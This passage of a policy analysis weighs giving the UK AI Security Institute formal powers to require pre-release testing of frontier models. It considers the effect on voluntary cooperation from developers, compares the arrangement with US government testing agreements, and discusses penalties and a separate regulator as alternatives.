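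The United States now reviews models itself, which weakens any complaint that testing is hostile to American companies, but not the complaint about who sees the results. An agreement to share tests, or to let AISI rely on American tests where it could check them, would reduce the cost to developers and the chance of a dispute.

### Voluntary cooperation might suffer

AISI depends on informal help from developers' engineers, who explain how a model works, lend early versions and discuss problems before anyone has written them down. If every answer could lead to a fine, lawyers would review each one first, and AISI might receive less help than it does now. It could then find fewer vulnerabilities before models are released. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its pre-release tests have identified dozens.

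US government testing of frontier models is still formally voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the US government can restrict a model if it dislikes the result, and developers presumably consider this when they agree to testing. AISI has no comparable power to back its requests.

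Parliament could preserve much of the informal relationship between AISI and developers by giving the power to issue formal notices to a different regulator. AISI would keep testing by agreement, and the regulator would send a notice only if a developer refused to cooperate or stopped cooperating. AISI's staff could promise not to pass on candid remarks, except those that revealed a serious danger or a deliberate attempt to mislead.

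A penalty might also make cooperation easier to sustain. At present, a developer that allows a thorough test risks a finding that a rival can avoid by refusing. If refusal became expensive for both, the developer that allowed the test would no longer be at a disadvantage.
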